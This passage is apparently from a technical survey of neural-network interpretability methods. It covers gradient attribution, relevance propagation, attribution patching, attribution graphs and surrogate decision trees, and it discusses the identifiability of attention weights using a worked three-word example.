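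Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that contains no signal and for which the model's score is close to zero. For text, they use zero vectors. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, argue that these two requirements can conflict. An object detector, for example, returns nonzero box coordinates even for a completely black image. They propose choosing the baseline from the input alone and stating explicitly that the attribution explains the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. They also show that gradient × input is integrated gradients with a zero baseline and a single step, so anyone who uses it has implicitly chosen a baseline.

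Cui and Fan go further and propose judging attributions by how closely they add up to that difference. This checks the arithmetic of the integral well, but it can't establish that an attribution is faithful. In the three-word model, the attribution (0.5, 0, 0) adds up exactly, even though it assigns the whole difference to a word that lowers the output.

### Grad-CAM

Pixel-level gradients can also fail to distinguish between classes. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows a picture of a cat and a dog for which guided backpropagation, a method that modifies the gradient, produces nearly identical maps for the two classes. The paper's alternative stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. A convolutional network slides small filters over an image, and each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map, that records how strongly the filter responded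 at each location. Later feature maps tend to respond to larger patterns, such as parts of objects, and still record roughly where those patterns are.

Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over all Z positions in each feature map A^k, then uses these averages to combine the maps:

w_k = (1/Z)·Σ_i Σ_j ∂y/∂A^k_ij

L = ReLU(Σ_k w_k·A^k)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Selvaraju and colleagues included it because they wanted only regions that support the class, and without it the maps located objects less accurately. Because of ReLU, a Grad-CAM map can't show what counted against a class. The map is also coarse. At the last convolutional layer of the networks they used, it has 14 × 14 cells, and it is then stretched over the whole image.

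When the box-drawing test was repeated on one network with a single guess per image, Grad-CAM's boxes were wrong 56.5% of the time, compared with 61.1% for saliency maps. This test measures whether a map covers the object that people labelled. If a model recognizes boats by the water around them, a map that accurately shows this should do badly on the test.

### Changing the backward rule

The methods so far use true gradients, but another group replaces some of the slopes in the backward pass with other quantities. The simplest changes concern ReLU, which many networks apply after each layer. Its slope is 1 for a positive input and 0 for a negative one, so ordinary backpropagation passes a signal through only if the forward input was positive. An earlier method, the deconvolutional network, instead passes the signal only if the backward signal is positive. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues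 (2014) require both conditions in *Striving for Simplicity* and call the result guided backpropagation.

Guided backpropagation was designed to show more clearly what activates units deep inside a network, and it does. But it discards every negative signal during the backward pass, so it can miss inputs that lower the output. Springenberg and colleagues note that it doesn't compute a true gradient. Sharp pictures are weak evidence that the method is faithful to the network, and later tests with randomized parameters gave further reason to doubt that it is.

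#### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, changed the rule to deal with saturation. Their method, DeepLIFT, runs the model on the input and on a reference input, which plays the same role as a baseline. At each nonlinear step, it replaces the slope with the ratio of the two differences:

m = Δy/Δx

It then multiplies and adds these ratios as the chain rule does with slopes, so the contributions sum to the difference between the two outputs. For the curve f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), the ratio is 0.993/1, which gives the right answer in one step instead of a hundred.

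DeepLIFT can also reveal importance that ablation misses. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a network whose output rises with i₁ + i₂ until the sum reaches 1 and then stays flat. If both inputs are 1, removing either one leaves the output unchanged and both gradients are zero, so leave-one-out and saliency methods would assign no importance to either input. With a reference of zero, DeepLIFT assigns each input a contribution of 0.5.

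The cost is that the answer can depend on how someone built the network. Sundararajan and colleagues prove this with two networks that compute the same function:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both output 1. With a reference of zero, DeepLIFT's basic rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g, whereas integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. The chain rule guarantees that true gradients depend only on the function, but it doesn't hold for the ratios of finite differences that DeepLIFT uses. The difference between DeepLIFT's attributions is a defect if they are meant to explain how the output depends on the input, which is the same for f and g, but not necessarily if they are meant to explain the steps inside the network.

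#### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output as a quantity of "relevance" and divides it among the units of each earlier layer. If unit i has activation a_i and connects to unit j with weight w_ij, the basic rule is:

R_i = Σ_j [a_i·w_ij / (Σ_k a_k·w_kj + ε)]·R_j

Each unit receives relevance in proportion to what it added to the next layer. The small number ε prevents division by a value close to zero. If ε is negligible and there are no bias terms (constants added at each step), the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) describes this conservation as LRP's advantage over gradients, which can shrink or explode as they pass through many layers.

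Shrikumar and colleagues showed in 2016 that the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation reduces to gradient × input in a ReLU network, because the rule's denominators cancel from one layer to the next. If the network also has no bias terms, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT's basic rule give the same result when their baselines are zero. These methods differ because real networks have biases and other kinds of nonlinear steps. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) extends the equivalence with gradient × input to any activation function that passes through the origin. That claim is too broad, since it fails for tanh, which passes through the origin. For tanh(x) at x = 3, DeepLIFT gives 0.995 and gradient × input gives 0.030.

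#### LRP for transformers

Transformers multiply attention weights by values, and the basic LRP rule doesn't cover this product because both factors depend on the input. An early solution treated the attention weights as constants and sent all the relevance through the values. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, splits the relevance equally between the weights and the values. It then sends the weights' half back through the softmax to the queries and keys. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) explains that AttnLRP can be computed in a single backward pass, as the input times a modified gradient.

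For the three-word model, AttnLRP's rules give exactly half of gradient × input. The table compares each method's results with each word's effect, measured as the output with the word minus the output without it.

| Method | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of each word (leave-one-out) | −0.50 | 0.63 | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| Gradient × input | −0.54 | 1.09 | −0.10 | 0.46 |
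| Integrated gradients | −0.22 | 0.93 | −0.20 | 0.50 |
| Attention held fixed | 0 | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.50 |
| AttnLRP | −0.27 | 0.55 | −0.05 | 0.23 |

Holding attention fixed matches leave-one-out best for words 2 and 3 but misses word 1 entirely. AttnLRP's total is less than 0.5 because its softmax rule assigns the rest to a constant term that belongs to no word.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) raises two objections to AttnLRP. First, the equal split depends on the order of multiplication. If a program computes a·b·c as (a·b)·c, c gets half of the relevance and a gets a quarter, but if it computes a·(b·c), a gets half and c gets a quarter. Second, leaving out the softmax rule, and so treating attention weights as constants, brought the scores closer to leave-one-out, especially in the middle and later layers. In the three-word model, however, leaving out the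 rule hides the largest effect of word 1. The rule therefore seems to capture a real influence but estimate it poorly in large models.

Researchers continue to adapt LRP to new models and questions. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) defines rules for basic operations, such as addition and multiplication, so that researchers don't have to write new ones for each type of layer. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applies LRP to a language model's mistakes. It starts from the difference between the logits of the wrong token and an alternative, so evidence that raises both equally cancels out, and the attribution explains why the model scored one token higher than the other.

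### Estimating the effect of internal components

The backward pass also produces a slope for every intermediate value, so gradients can estimate how much an attention head or a single unit matters. The direct way to measure this is activation patching. A researcher replaces a component's activation z with another value z′, often taken from a run on a different prompt, and records the change in the output. That requires a separate run for every component. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2023, estimates the change from the slope:

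change in y ≈ (z′ − z)·∂y/∂z

Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every component. If z′ is zero, the formula estimates the effect of an ablation and equals gradient × input with the sign reversed.

In the three-word model, setting word 2's attention score to zero while leaving its value unchanged lowers the output by 0.375. Attribution patching multiplies the slope, 0.45, by the 1.10 fall in the score and predicts a drop of 0.49, about a third too large. Nanda compared such estimates with true patching in a small language model and found them good for the outputs of individual heads but poor for whole residual vectors, where a patch makes a much larger change.

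Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied the errors systematically in 2024. They found two ways in which the estimate can miss an important component:

- **Saturated attention.** Suppose a head chooses between two tokens and gives the first a weight of 0.993. Lowering that token's score by 10 would cut its weight to 0.007. But softmax is so flat at this point that the slope predicts a fall of only 0.07.
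- **Cancellation.** A component may affect the output directly and also through later layers, with opposite signs. If the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in either can hide the component.

One correction to attribution patching handles saturated attention by recalculating the softmax with the new queries and keys instead of relying on its slope. Another handles cancellation by repeating the backward pass several times, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time. These corrections reduced the number of missed components, but attribution patching is still best used to choose which components to actually patch.

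### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients to draw a diagram of the computation behind a single answer. The method first trains a replacement for the model's feed-forward networks. The replacement is made of features, which are rarely active units that often correspond to something recognizable, such as a place or a grammatical role. For a given prompt, the method adds error terms to correct the replacement's mistakes. It also holds the attention weights and the factors that rescale each vector at their values from the original run.

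With those quantities fixed, the input to each feature is a linear function of the features before it. A feature's activation times the gradient is then its exact contribution to a later feature within the replacement model, so saturation isn't a problem. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows from the prompt's tokens, through the features, to the output. To check a graph, researchers change a feature in the original model and see whether the output responds as the graph predicts.

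When the attention weights are fixed, the graph can show which information a head moved but not why the head attended to that position. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and the model later completes "Aunt" with "Sally", a graph can trace the answer back to the earlier name but can't show how the head found that name among the other words. With fixed weights, the attribution in the three-word model is (0, 0.6, −0.1), so word 1 would have no arrow to the output, even though removing it doubles the output.

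Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues addressed this gap later in 2025 in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. The query and the key behind an attention score are each approximately a sum of contributions from features. Multiplying out their dot product gives one term for each pair of features, so a researcher can see which pairs made the score high. In the "Aunt Sally" case, one such pair might be a feature for "aunt" at the current position and a feature for "the name of an aunt" at the earlier position.

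This explains the scores before softmax, but the weights also depend on how each score compares with the others. A complete account of word 1 would include its high score, how much that score reduces the attention on word 2, and how much of word 2's value the model loses as a result.

### Jacobian Scopes

Most gradient methods for language models explain the logit of one chosen token. When many continuations are reasonable, as in translation, that choice can be arbitrary. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, offer attributions for other aspects of the prediction. They consider the model's final vector y, which determines all the logits, and the Jacobian J_t, a table of the slopes of every entry of y with respect to every entry of token t's input vector. The score of token t is:

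influence_t = ‖vᵀ·J_t‖

The direction v specifies what to explain, and the score measures how far a small change to the token could move y in that direction. A single backward pass gives the scores for all tokens. There are three versions:

- Semantic Scope uses the direction that raises the logit of a chosen token. This is close to a plain saliency map.
- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change to y would most alter the model's probabilities for all tokens.
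- Temperature Scope uses the direction of y itself. Making y longer multiplies every logit by the same factor, which makes the model more confident.

To test the scores, Liu and colleagues replaced the most influential 5%, 10% or 20% of tokens with vectors of zeros. They then measured how much the log-probability of the correct next token fell and combined the results into one number. A larger fall indicates better scores. They tested six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on a word-prediction task and a German-to-English translation task.

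In 10 of the 12 combinations, the best Scope significantly beat the better of gradient × input and integrated gradients. The margins were often small. On word prediction with the smallest Llama model, Fisher Scope scored 1.32, gradient × input 1.28 and random choice 0.26. Temperature Scope did better with a small Qwen model, scoring 1.86 against 1.72. Integrated gradients won clearly in one case, translation with the larger Gemma model. The comparison slightly favours the Scopes, because it uses the best of three Scopes for each combination, chosen after the results were known, but the best of only two older methods.

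Fisher and Temperature Scopes did surprisingly well, given that the test measures the effect on the correct token and neither method uses that token. Liu and colleagues suggest that the input tokens that most affect the whole distribution are also the ones its likely predictions depend on.

The scores are lengths, so they have no sign. In the three-word model, Semantic Scope would give 0.54, 1.09 and 0.10, without indicating that words 1 and 3 lower the output. The scores are also based on slopes at a single point, so they can be small for a token that a saturated model depends on. Liu and colleagues found raised scores for the earliest tokens in a series of random numbers, which they attributed to attention sinks.

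## How a surrogate tree is grown from a model's answers

Growing a surrogate tree requires only query access to the model. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a set of inputs, such as the model's training examples or new ones that a program generates.
2. Run the model on each input and record the output.
3. Grow a decision tree that predicts those outputs from the inputs.
4. Prune the tree by removing questions that do little to improve its match with the model.
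5. Compare the tree with the model on inputs that played no part in growing it.

The true answers don't matter here. If a bank's model wrongly refuses a reliable customer, a good surrogate tree refuses that customer too.

Finding the best possible tree is usually impractical, as *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (2025) notes, so most algorithms choose one question at a time. They try every available question, keep the one that best separates the outputs, and repeat the search in each branch. A common measure of separation is the Gini impurity, 1 − Σ_c p_c², where p_c is the share of inputs in class c. It is zero when all inputs in a branch have the same label. For numerical outputs, algorithms usually choose the question that leaves the outputs in each branch closest to their mean, and each leaf predicts the mean of its outputs.

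### Scoring the match

For a model f, a tree T and n held-out inputs, the basic fidelity score for labels is:

fidelity = (1/n)·Σ_i 1[T(x_i) = f(x_i)]

The bracketed term is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the model refuses 2% of applicants, a tree that never refuses anyone still matches the model on 98% of them. Some researchers therefore report an F1 score, which stays low unless the tree refuses most of the applicants the model refuses and few others.

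For numerical outputs, the usual scores are the mean squared error and R²:

MSE = (1/n)·Σ_i (f(x_i) − T(x_i))²

R² = 1 − Σ_i (f(x_i) − T(x_i))² / Σ_i (f(x_i) − f̄)²

Here f̄ is the model's average output. An R² of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the tree does no better than always predicting the average. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses R² for surrogates that cover the area around one input. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) uses the square root of the MSE, calculated over 50,000 generated points near the input. Both scores depend on where the test inputs come from as well as on the tree.

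### The three-word model as a tree

The three-word model has only eight possible inputs, so a tree can learn from all of them, with none held out. Suppose the label is "output above 0". Exactly the four inputs that contain word 2 have this label, so a single question, "Is word 2 present?", reproduces all eight answers. Words 1 and 3 change the output (removing word 1 from the input 111 doubles it), but they never move it across 0, so they don't appear in the tree.

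If the cutoff is 0.55, three inputs are above it: 010, 011 and 110. The Gini impurity of the eight labels is 0.47. Splitting on word 2 lowers the average impurity to 0.19, while splitting on word 1 or word 3 lowers it only to 0.44. The tree therefore starts with word 2 again, and this one question is enough to match the model on seven of the eight inputs. The exception is 111, the input we want to explain, which the tree puts above the cutoff although the model's output is 0.5. A tree needs three questions to get 111 right and still match the model on the other seven inputs, so a limit of one or two questions would leave the error in place.

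A tree fitted to the numbers also splits on word 2 first, and then on word 1 where word 2 is present:

| Branch | Tree's prediction | Model's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Word 2 absent | −0.115 | 0, −0.333, 0, −0.125 |
| Word 2 present, word 1 absent | 1.1 | 1.2, 1.0 |
| Words 1 and 2 both present | 0.55 | 0.6, 0.5 |

R² is 0.81 after the first split and 0.95 after the second. The tree correctly shows that word 1 roughly halves the output when word 2 is present, which is impossible to see from the attention weights alone. But it doesn't show that word 1 does this by drawing attention away from word 2, since any model with the same eight outputs would produce the same tree.

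A tree grown from queries is a second model. It contains none of the original model's parameters or intermediate values, and its splits need not correspond to any step in the original model.

The choice of inputs matters as much as the number of questions. If every input in the sample contained word 2, the numerical tree would split on word 1 first and could not include word 2.

### TREPAN

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) introduced TREPAN, the best-known early algorithm for this task. TREPAN treats the network as an oracle that can label any input. Earlier methods often required a particular type of network or training procedure, but TREPAN works with any classifier. Craven and Shavlik tested it on networks that diagnosed heart disease, recognized stretches of DNA and predicted the party of members of Congress from their votes.

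#### Generated queries

An ordinary tree algorithm runs short of data as the tree gets deeper. If 400 examples divide evenly at every question, only 25 reach each node after four questions. TREPAN makes up the shortfall by generating new inputs that satisfy every condition on the path to the node, and the network labels them. In the 1996 experiments, TREPAN used at least 1,000 inputs to choose each question.

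To generate an input, TREPAN draws each feature's value separately from that feature's distribution in the training data, so it can produce combinations that never occur in reality, such as a two-year-old with a driving licence. In his doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven (1996) reduced this problem by estimating the distributions again at nodes where the data looked significantly different. This preserves some connections between features, but it made almost no difference to fidelity in his six classification tasks.

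Generated inputs helped in three of the six tasks and did serious harm in one, a system that diagnosed faults on telephone lines, where fidelity was 89.3% with them and over 95% without them. Craven attributed this to known dependencies among the features, which the generator did not reproduce. The tree had to fit the system's answers to many inputs that real telephone lines would not produce.

#### Best-first growth

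Most tree algorithms finish one branch before they start on the next. TREPAN instead expands the node where there is most room to improve the match with the network:

f(N) = reach(N)·(1 − fidelity(N))

Here reach(N) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at node N, and fidelity(N) is how often the tree agrees with the network on them. A node that receives 40% of inputs and agrees with the network on 90% of them scores 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. A node that receives 10% of inputs and agrees on half of them scores 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first.

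This order lets a user stop growing the tree at any size and still have the questions that seemed most valuable. Craven and Shavlik allowed 15 questions, enough for a complete tree four levels deep. A node also becomes a leaf when the network almost certainly gives the same answer to nearly all the inputs that reach that node. Under the formula in the thesis, 52 identical answers in a row are enough when both tolerances are set at 5%. A leaf can therefore contain rare exceptions, which may include the person asking for an explanation.

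TREPAN's final pruning step merges branches whose leaves all give the same answer, which makes the tree smaller without changing any prediction.

#### m-of-n splits

A split in a TREPAN tree can combine several conditions. An m-of-n split tests whether at least m of n conditions are true, such as at least two of "chest pain", "high blood pressure" and "over 60". An ordinary tree needs five single-condition splits to express this rule. TREPAN starts from the best single condition and adds others one at a time, either keeping m the same or raising it by 1. In the thesis version, TREPAN keeps an added condition only if it significantly changes how the split divides the inputs.

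These splits make trees shorter but each question harder to read. They also give the algorithm more ways to reach the same fidelity. With the 0.55 cutoff, for example, a split could test whether at least two of these are true: word 2 is present, word 1 is absent, word 3 is absent. Like the question about word 2 alone, this test matches seven of the eight answers. But its one error is on the empty input instead of 111, and it suggests that all three words matter. Because the two trees have equal fidelity, that measure can't be used to choose the better explanation.

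### Active sampling and checkable rules

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, also generate new inputs at each node, but they use a richer description of the data, a mixture of Gaussians, which represents it as several overlapping clusters. They treat the features as independent within each cluster. But one cluster might contain mostly older patients with high cholesterol and another mostly younger patients without it, so the generated patients keep some of the link between age and cholesterol.

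Each path through the tree limits some features to a range, such as ages from 50 to 65. The algorithm works out how likely each cluster is to produce an input within all the ranges, picks a cluster accordingly, and draws values from inside the ranges. An earlier method by Breiman and Shang generated inputs across the whole space and discarded those that didn't reach the node. After ten evenly balanced questions, it would discard more than 99.9% of them. With enough samples, the new algorithm's tree approaches the one the same greedy procedure would build from unlimited data. Even that tree may differ from the model, because it is only the best the greedy procedure can do at the chosen size.

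In one example, Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree from a random forest that predicted the risk of diabetes. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the extracted tree classed those with certain other diagnoses, including a fungal nail infection, as low risk. A physician knew of no medical link between these diagnoses and diabetes, but suggested that patients who had them were more likely to have seen a doctor recently and received advice on prevention. The researchers then confirmed the pattern in both the forest and the data. If a hospital used the forest to decide who needed preventive care, it might overlook people at high risk.

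A list of the most important features would have missed this rule. The diagnoses in that part of the tree mattered only for a subgroup, so none were among the forest's 40 most influential features. A surrogate tree gives no detail about the model's internals, but its rules apply to whole groups of inputs and use terms that a specialist can recognize. Anyone with query access can check those rules against the model.

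In *REASONX*, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) automate some of this checking. Their program turns each path through a tree into a set of linear inequalities, so a user can ask about a case that is only partly described, for example by fixing an applicant's age and asking which incomes would lead to approval. The answers are exact for the tree, but they hold for the original model only as far as the tree matches it. State and colleagues therefore also consider fidelity at each leaf. In the one-question tree for the 0.55 cutoff, overall fidelity is 7/8, but at the leaf that contains 111 it is 3/4.

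Bastani and colleagues make the stronger claim that a tree that approximates the original model well "mirrors the computation" of that model. The three-word model is a counterexample, because a tree can match all eight labels without any equivalent of the softmax or the weighted sum. Their other paper from the same year, *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), claims only that a good tree reflects the model's statistical properties. This is much easier to defend if the inputs used to measure the match resemble the ones people care about.

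### Trees around a single input

A local tree uses all of its few questions near one input, where the model's behaviour may be simpler, while a global tree has to spread them across all the inputs. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) introduces LORE, a method that grows a new tree for each prediction.

LORE starts with copies of the input x and changes them over ten generations, mixing values between copies and replacing some at random. One run favours neighbours that receive the same answer as x, and scores each candidate z as follows:

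fitness(z) = 1[f(z) = f(x)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − 1[z = x]

The distance d runs from 0 to 1, so close neighbours score higher, while the last term penalizes exact copies. A second run favours neighbours that receive a different answer from the model. The two runs together produce a balanced set of inputs on both sides of the decision boundary. LORE then grows a tree on the model's answers to these inputs.

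The path that x follows becomes the explanation. In an example from the paper, the model refuses a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. The path gives the rule "age at most 25, job is clerk, income at most 900: deny". LORE then finds the paths to the opposite answer that require the fewest changes. In the tree, either an income above 900 or a different type of job would lead to approval.

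Guidotti and colleagues measure fidelity on the same neighbours that trained the tree, so the score may be too favourable. They also report whether the tree gives the model's answer for x itself, which they call a hit. The three-word model with the 0.55 cutoff shows why both measures are needed. Of the three inputs that differ from 111 by one word, the model puts 011 and 110 above the cutoff and 101 below it. A tree that splits only on word 2 matches the model on all three, so its fidelity is perfect, but it gives the wrong answer for 111.

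Balancing the neighbours also means that half of them receive a different answer from the one x receives, even if such inputs are rare in practice. The tree can show where the model's answer changes, but the number of neighbours at each leaf doesn't measure how common those cases are.

### Soft trees

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, made trees easier to train on images by replacing each yes-or-no question with a probability. At node i, the probability of taking the right-hand branch is:

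p_i(x) = σ(β·(x·w_i + b_i))

The vector w_i, called a filter, contains one learned weight for each pixel, and b_i is a learned constant. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and a larger β pushes that value closer to 0 or 1. Each leaf holds a set of class probabilities that is the same for every input. The designer chooses the size of the tree in advance, and training adjusts all the filters and leaves together by gradient descent. TREPAN instead fixes each question before it chooses the next.

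The tree is trained on the network's probabilities as well as the true labels. The probabilities contain more information than a single label, such as how much a particular 3 resembles an 8 according to the network. On a standard set of handwritten digits, a tree with eight levels classified 94.45% correctly when trained on the true labels alone. Adding the network's probabilities raised this to 96.76%, compared with 99.21% for the network. These figures measure accuracy rather than fidelity to the network, and training partly on true labels can pull the tree away from the network's answers where they are wrong.

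An explanation consists of the filters along the most probable path. Some are easy to interpret, such as one that detects the strokes that would turn a 3 into an 8. But each filter has a weight for each of the 784 pixels, so a path through eight levels involves 6,272 weights. That makes it much harder to interpret than a simple test such as "Is the income above 30,000?"

Frosst and Hinton propose using their tree in place of the network, so the path through the tree is a faithful explanation of the prediction that people receive. It would be a mistake to present that path as the reason for the network's prediction, because the tree, in their words, "works in a completely different way" from the network.

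### Trees built with access to the model

If the original model is itself a collection of decision trees, it is possible to build a single tree that matches it on every input. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, start by collecting every threshold in the original trees. The thresholds divide the space of inputs into boxes, and within each box the vote always has the same result. The method then finds the smallest single tree that gives the right answer in every box. For a region R that contains several boxes, the minimum depth Φ is:

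Φ(R) = 0 if every box in R has the same answer; otherwise Φ(R) = min over splits of [1 + max(Φ(left), Φ(right))]

Suppose three one-question trees decide on a loan by majority vote. One approves if income is above 30,000, another if income is above 50,000, and the third if age is above 40. These thresholds divide applicants into six groups, but a surrogate tree that splits on age first needs only two levels. It approves applicants over 40 if their income is above 30,000, and everyone else if their income is above 50,000. This matches the vote for every possible applicant.

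The number of boxes grows quickly. Ten features with nine thresholds each produce ten billion boxes. Finding the smallest tree is NP-hard, although the method succeeded on many practical datasets. A faster version guarantees the same answers but not the smallest tree. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) reports that trees built to match the model on every possible input contain many regions that contribute little to classifying the data.

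Because this method reads the thresholds from the original trees, the new tree does contain some of the model's parameters, but it discards part of the computation. In the loan example, a 45-year-old with an income of 60,000 gets all three votes, while one with an income of 40,000 gets only two. Both reach the same leaf of the new tree, which doesn't record the margin.

Neural networks have no such built-in list of thresholds. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) describes an algorithm that uses a network's internal structure to find a tree faster than known query-based methods. The algorithm relies on the network's internal values representing the paths of a suitable tree. If they do, the tree's splits correspond to something inside the network, but that is a strong assumption to make about any particular network.

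Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, use the model's parameters in another way. They study a simple model that classifies items in a network, such as academic papers linked by citations. For each paper, they use the parameters to find a minimal set of words, drawn from that paper and those linked to it, that guarantees the predicted class. They then grow shallow trees on these words and read off general rules. However, the selection already depends on the predicted class. As with the word selectors that Jacovi and Goldberg examined, a tree may recover the prediction partly from which words were selected, so high fidelity is weaker support for these rules than it would be for rules about the original text.

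## What can be proved about each kind of extracted evidence

Two networks can give the same output for every possible input but compute it in different ways. An extractor can reveal something about a model's internal steps only if it can return different evidence for two such networks. Input gradients are the same for both, because they depend only on the function being computed. A surrogate tree grown from queries is also the same for both when the inputs and the algorithm are the same. Attention weights, gradients at internal components and altered backward rules can return different evidence for the two networks.

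Such a pair is easy to build from the three-word model. For the input 111, its attention weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A twin model can compute these numbers in an earlier step, multiply each word's value by three times its number, and then average the results with equal attention weights. For 111, the multiplied values are 0, 1.8 and −0.3, which average to 0.5, the same output as the original model's. The two models give the same output on every input, so they have the same gradients and the same surrogate tree, but the twin's attention weights are all one third.

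As with DeepLIFT, such a difference is a defect only if the evidence is meant to explain how the output depends on the input. Sundararajan and colleagues had that purpose in mind and required an attribution method to give identical results for networks that compute the same function. Any method that meets this requirement cannot tell such networks apart.

### Many attention weights, one output

Even within one network, a head's output may not determine its attention weights. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved this by counting equations. Let a be the row of attention weights that one position gives to d_s tokens. Let T be the matrix whose rows are the tokens' value vectors after the head's output matrix has transformed them. The head adds a·T to that position, and a change ã in the weights makes no difference if:

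ã·T = 0

Each value vector has d_v entries, so T has rank at most d_v, and this condition gives at most d_v independent equations in d_s unknowns. That leaves at least d_s − d_v free directions. The new weights must still sum to 1, so the entries of ã must sum to 0, which can remove one more direction. With 1,000 tokens and value vectors of 128 entries, at least 1,000 − 128 − 1 = 871 directions are free.

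The new weights must also stay above zero. Softmax weights are always positive, so a small enough step in any free direction keeps them above zero. But the step may have to be tiny if the head puts nearly all its weight on an attention sink, because the other weights are then already close to zero.

In the three-word model, each value is a single number, so the weights have 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 free direction, which is (−3, 1, 2). For every 0.03 taken from the weight on word 1, word 2 gains 0.01 and word 3 gains 0.02. Moving the weights from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) leaves the output at 0.5. The weight on word 1 can be anything between 0 and 0.75 without changing the output.

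This undermines the claim that different attention weights would have produced a different output. It doesn't cast doubt on which weights the model used, because a researcher reads them out directly. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, argue that a faithful explanation must support such claims about what would have happened with different weights. They accept that the problem may be harmless in some tasks. A film review can contain several passages that each justify a favourable label, and attention to any one of them would be enough.

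#### Which alternatives can the model reach?

In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021), Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues objected that the proof ignores how attention weights are computed. A head computes its scores by multiplying queries by keys, each with d_k entries, so its table of scores has rank at most d_k. Many alternative weights would require a higher rank. For film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, they constructed 1,000 alternative sets of weights per review and worked out the scores that would produce them. Every set required a table of full rank, which is more than the head's limit of 64.

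This is good evidence that most alternatives are unreachable, but a random sample can't show that all of them are. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that the weights can still be non-unique. They suggest giving models shorter keys or longer value vectors, and found that such models classified text about as well as ordinary ones.

The proof is also limited because an alternative set of weights preserves the output for one input, but the parameters that produce those weights may change the output for others. For example, the three-word model would produce the weights (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) for 111 if its attention scores were (0, ln(4/3), 0), but its output for 011 would then be 0.5 instead of 1.0.

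#### Removing the free part

Brunner and colleagues propose splitting the weights into a part in the directions where ã·T = 0 and a part perpendicular to them. Only the perpendicular part, which they call effective attention, affects the output. In a version of BERT with 64-entry value vectors, effective and raw attention were identical for texts of up to 64 tokens and became less similar as texts got longer. The large weights on separator tokens in the middle layers mostly disappeared from effective attention, which fits Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that these weights multiply short vectors.

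In the three-word model, effective attention is (0, 0.2, −0.1). It correctly gives word 1 no direct contribution, but the numbers don't sum to 1 and one is negative, so they are no longer shares. Effective attention depends only on the values and the output, so every set of weights that produces an output of 0.5 has the same effective attention, and it can't show which set the head used.

Naim and Asher modify the method so that the result still sums to 1, and call it efficient attention. For the three-word model, it gives (0.32, 0.39, 0.29), which ranks word 2 highest. Efficient attention can be negative, although they claim to prove that it can't. For example, if the weights are (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and the values are 0, 1 and 2, efficient attention is (0.82, 0.33, −0.15).

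### What a gradient determines

The gradient of a linear model, f(x) = w·x + b, is w, so a single gradient gives every weight and leaves only the constant b unknown. By the Rizzo framework's standard, the gradient's explanatory potential is almost as high as possible.

A network with one layer of ReLU units is linear in pieces:

f(x) = Σ_i c_i·ReLU(w_i·x + b_i)

∂f/∂x = Σ c_i·w_i, summed over the units that are active at x

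A single gradient contains no information about inactive units and combines the active ones. More gradients can separate them. If only unit i switches on between two nearby inputs, the gradient changes by exactly c_i·w_i. In *SoK*, a review of attacks that use explanations to copy models, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) cite a proof that about h·log h gradients are enough to recover such a network with h units, under certain independence conditions. In a related experiment on handwritten digits, copying a network to 95% accuracy took 10 gradients, compared with 1,000 labels. However, an explanation of one prediction usually includes only one gradient.

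#### Adding the same amount to every logit

Two classifiers can produce identical probabilities and still have different logit gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add an arbitrary function g to the logit of every class:

f̃_i(x) = f_i(x) + g(x)

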